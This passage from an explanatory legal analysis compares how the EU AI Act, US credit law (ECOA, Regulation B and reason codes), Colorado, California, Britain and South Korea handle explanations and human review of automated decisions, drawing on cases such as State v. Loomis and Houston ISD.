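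As worded, the postponement does not include Article 86. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, and no amendment changes that article. The updated list of dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision without a date of its own. The legislators' reasons for the delay, late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, also have little to do with explanations. An employer can tell an applicant what part a score played without a technical standard.

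Two other provisions may still leave Article 86 with little to apply to. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed rules. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so anyone can tell which systems it covers without relying on Article 6.

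The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed date, the AI Act applies to "operators" (a term that includes deployers) only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The rule makes an exception for the Act's prohibited practices, but not for Article 86. *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the Bavarian business association vbw, confirms that the rule protects deployers as well as suppliers.

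Taken literally, the transitional rule would let an employer buy a hiring program in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2030. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The recital on the rule counts against the literal reading because it mostly discusses product design and certification, which are unrelated to explaining a decision to an applicant. But a recital can't override the wording of an article.

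Commentators describe the postponement differently. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that obligations keep their dates unless the amendment specifically addresses them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems in general. The legal blog Data Protection Report gives the same date for the obligations of deployers and providers, without mentioning Article 86. It also reports that most member states were not on track to set up their supervisory authorities by August 2026, so an applicant might have no authority to complain to.

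Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the narrow view holds, but the transitional rule gives employers and lenders a strong argument that they have no duties under it for systems they already use. If a recruiter took a real part in the decision, a rejected applicant may for now have no enforceable EU right to an explanation, only the GDPR right to see the personal data the employer holds.

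## What explanation do the United States and other countries require?

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the rules make no exception for complex models. Outside credit, newer state laws mostly require operators to describe the system and offer human review. When a government agency makes the decision, the constitutional right to due process may also entitle the person to check the result.

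### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a bank that refuses someone a car loan has 30 days from receiving the complete application to notify the applicant. It must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

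*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons a bank gives an applicant to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

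A US bank that denies credit doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant may have to guess what would have been long enough. The Court of Justice of the EU goes further and requires operators to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.

### From a score to reason codes

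Lenders call the standard phrases in these notices reason codes. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To choose the reasons, the bank can compare the applicant's points with an average:

gap for factor i = average points for factor i − applicant's points for factor i

The CFPB accepts comparisons with either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scored 150.

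| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of borderline applicants | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Debts | 45 | 60 | 15 | 70 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 35 | 5 | 38 | 8 |

If the bank gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with borderline applicants produces "length of residence" and "debts", while comparing the applicant with all applicants produces "payment history" and "length of residence". The regulation accepts either method, although the applicant learns about payment history only from the second. The reasons also aren't advice on how to get approved. An applicant who raised their points for both residence and debts to the borderline average would gain 40 points and still be 10 short.

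For a scorecard, where the factors add up, SHAP gives the same result as this calculation. Each factor's Shapley value is the gap with its sign reversed, provided the program fills in hidden factors with values drawn at random from the comparison group. A bank with a learned model can therefore run SHAP with borderline applicants as the comparison group and report the factors that lowered the score most.

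The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons. That condition is hard to apply when factors interact, because the model then has no separate points for each factor. Suppose high debts alone lower an applicant's score by 10 points, a new job alone also lowers it by 10, and the two together lower it by 60. SHAP assigns 30 points to each. A bank that instead measured how much the score would rise without each factor would get 50 for each. If short residence independently lowers the score by another 40 points, it ranks first under SHAP and last under the bank's method. The bank could defend both rankings because there is no scorecard result to judge them against.

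### Models that read an applicant's documents

Suppose the bank also asks for bank statements and a letter explaining a gap in employment, and uses a model to process them. Reason codes still work if a language model only extracts figures, such as monthly income, and a scorecard makes the decision. But the code "income" would be accurate even if the language model had missed a page and recorded $1,800 instead of $3,100. The commentary requires the bank to name the factor but not the value it used. Printing the value as well would cost the bank almost nothing and let the applicant spot the mistake.

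The method fails if a text classifier scores the letter directly, because averages require every applicant to have a value for the same factors, and a sentence about a divorce may appear in only one letter. The bank could define broader factors, such as the length of the employment gap, and rewrite the letter to change one at a time. This would reveal only the influences that someone at the bank thought to test, so "employment history" might not accurately describe the factor the classifier scored.

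An image classifier may fit these rules more easily. If the bank's network scores photographs of the car that secures the loan, "condition of the car" could be a sufficient reason, because the bank doesn't have to explain what the network detected. The bank would still have to check that the network responded to the car and not to the driveway behind it.

If a general language model makes the decision, the bank might argue that it is using a "judgmental system", Regulation B's term for any method of evaluation other than a statistically sound scoring system derived from data on applicants. The reasons given under a judgmental system must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. This rule assumes a human decision-maker. Applied loosely to a language model, it would let the bank cite anything in the prompt, since the model processed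 all of it. But whatever system the bank uses, it must accurately describe the factors actually considered, so it should test the reasons the model gives before citing them.

Many lenders will combine a scorecard with a model that processes documents. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the component that the applicant failed. If the application passes the scorecard and the bank refuses it because of the documents, the bank can't use the scorecard's reason codes, even though they are easier to produce. If the scorecard result falls between approval and refusal, the reasons must come from both components.

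### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (Circular 2022-03, reported in the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In Circular 2023-03, it also warned them against choosing the nearest phrase from the regulation's sample checklist when it did not describe the real reason (CFPB, 2023). For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough.

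The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025. Lenders that use complex models must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted. A bank that wrote "our algorithm is too complex to explain" would still break the notice rule, and ECOA lets applicants sue. But lenders now have less reason to expect the bureau to pursue them for a vague notice, and applicants have lost a clear official statement to cite.

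A rule that the CFPB issued in April 2026, effective 21 July, affects what applicants can do with the reasons lenders give for refusing them. It removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group without adequate justification. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the provisions on notices of refusal are unchanged.

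Suppose a notice lists "location of residence", and the bank's use of location leads it to refuse Black applicants more often. Before the change, the applicant could have used the notice to start building a claim based on that effect. Under the amended regulation, the applicant needs evidence that the bank intended to discriminate, which a reason code won't supply. NCLC notes that applicants can still bring claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws. A court could also reject the bureau's interpretation of ECOA. One lawsuit against the rule is pending in Washington, D.C., and two organisations filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

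A separate rule of May 2026 also removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report to regulators on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A business owner can notice a suspicious reason in one letter, but showing that a lender gives that reason mostly to one group requires data from many letters.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It applies to any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an operator can't avoid the act just by having an employee approve each result.

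Suppose a landlord in Denver rejects a prospective tenant because of a low score from screening software. Within 30 days, the landlord must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of the tenant's rights to correct data and request a human review

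None of these is a reason for the decision. The landlord could perhaps meet the description requirement by writing, "Our screening software gave your application a low score, and we reject low-scoring applications." The 2024 law would have required the principal reasons. The attorney general's rules may still require more detail, because the act allows them to set standards for describing a system's role.

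The tenant can correct false data, such as the eviction of someone with the same name, but not a score or a prediction. The landlord must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the principal factors that produced the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's result.

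The reviewer is thus supposed to receive something like an explanation, but the tenant is not. If "principal factors" means the factors behind this tenant's score, the landlord needs the same imperfect methods as a lender. If it means the factors the software generally uses, a list from the developer is enough. In either case, the reviewer could look at the tenant's rent receipts and reach a new decision without understanding the score.

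The act excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model condenses a 40-page rental file into one paragraph and leaves out that the tenant successfully disputed a debt, the omission could decide the application. The landlord could still argue that the exclusion applies and no notice is due, because the model produced no score or recommendation.

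Lenders don't have to send a separate Colorado notice if their federal notice also meets the state's requirements. Under the act, lenders can combine the two by adding a short statement that they used an automated system and instructions for getting more information. A rejected borrower in Colorado should therefore receive the reasons for the rejection and some description of the system, while a rejected tenant or job applicant may receive only the description.

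A person whose motor claim was rejected would probably get nothing under this act. The act lists claims decisions among those it covers, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on discrimination by insurance algorithms. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. The act allows the state's insurance commissioner to write new rules on what insurers must disclose, but does not require the commissioner to do so.

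An older Colorado law may be more useful to the claimant. It treats an insurer's failure to give a prompt, reasonable explanation of a denial as an unfair practice if the failure is wilful or habitual. The explanation must refer to the policy and the facts or the law, and a photograph's score of 0.62 does not meet that requirement. The insurer would have to show, for example, that the damage was older than the policy, and a heat map over the rust would be weak evidence of that.

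Only the attorney general can enforce the new act's disclosure and review duties, so affected people cannot sue under it. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the operator normally gets 60 days to fix it. Operators must keep records of compliance for three years. These may include the system's version number, but the act doesn't expressly require operators to keep a working copy of the model, and nobody could rerun the decision without one.

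The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the draft of 11 August proposed detailed standards for disclosures, for human review and for deciding when a system materially influences a decision. A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The attorney general's office had kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

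Litigation has caused some confusion about whether the act will take effect. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and a federal court blocked enforcement of that law on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement remains suspended. But the order Scace describes concerned the 2024 law, which the new act replaces, so it is weak evidence that operators can ignore the new act.

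### California

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters review each score in this way would have duties in Colorado but not in California. The Californian rules also exclude many smaller businesses and do not list insurance among the decisions they cover.

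Where these rules apply, they give people more information about their own case. Before using the system, a business must explain what kinds of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output and what alternative process it offers. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information to generate the output, including the system's parameters and the specific result. For a scorecard, the parameters could be the points for each factor, which most people could follow. A list of a neural network's weights would not help them, so the business would have to describe the effect of the person's data another way.

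A business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some systems that employers use only to assess whether applicants can do a job, provided the systems work for that purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully. A rejected job applicant may therefore get information about the system but no appeal.

### What courts have required of government

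The US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This restricts public bodies, not private banks and insurers. Two court decisions on secret scoring systems show that much can depend on what the affected person can check.

A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores, which indicated a high risk of reoffending, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer kept secret how it weighed the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his answers and the public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

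The court nevertheless ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. These warnings describe the system's general weaknesses, and the court did not require an explanation of how it had produced Loomis's scores.

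The result was different in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017). A school district rated teachers with scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company didn't disclose its algorithm even to the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the access the company allowed. The federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The company could keep its algorithm secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the district had violated due process.

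Loomis could check his data, but the Houston teachers also needed to check the calculation. An agency could allow that check even if its learned model were opaque. If it kept the exact model and gave an expert access, the expert could confirm that a photograph scores 0.62 without being able to say why. With a general language model, the check could fail if the vendor had withdrawn the version that made the decision or if the model's answers varied between runs.

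A court can also reject a system because its results are unreliable. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho ruled against the state's formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, because flawed data made its results arbitrary. Such evidence comes from testing the formula on many people, so an explanation of one person's budget might not have revealed the problem.

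Recent lawsuits against private companies have relied on discrimination and contract law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates against older people. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which others in the same position can join. In February 2025, a court in Minnesota let patients pursue a claim that the insurer UnitedHealth had broken its contracts by using an algorithm instead of clinical staff to end coverage of their care. Neither court decided whether the allegations were true or recognised a general right to an explanation. But such lawsuits can force companies to disclose evidence about their systems that a rejected person could not otherwise get.

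### Britain and South Korea

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions that the country had inherited from the GDPR. It gives operators more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, but keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health or religion. Operators must tell people about significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer that rejected the car claim on its models' outputs alone would have to provide these safeguards.

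British law also keeps the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on that phrase, but they don't have to follow it. They could decide that a more general description is enough.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan decisions. They must have a way to explain the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, but only as far as this is technically feasible. A business might use this limit to avoid explaining a neural network, though it would be hard to argue that changing the input and rerunning the model is infeasible. Regulation B has no such limit. Korea's privacy law also lets people request an explanation or a human review of some fully automated decisions.

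Only a duty to give reasons requires an operator to find out what drove a particular decision. An operator can meet a duty to describe the system by using the developer's documentation, and a duty to provide human review by having a person decide the case again from the original evidence.

| Rules | Reasons for the decision | Description of the system | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Principal factors, but not how or why they counted | Not required | Not required |
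| Colorado's 2026 act | Not required by the act itself | Its role, with its name, version and data sources on request | If commercially reasonable |
| California's rules | On request, how the system processed the person's data | Before use | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions |
| British data law | Meaningful information about the logic, which may or may not cover the individual result | General information about automated decisions | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved |
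| South Korea's AI and privacy laws | Main criteria, with a feasibility limit in the AI act | Outline of the training data, with the same limit | On request, for some fully automated decisions |
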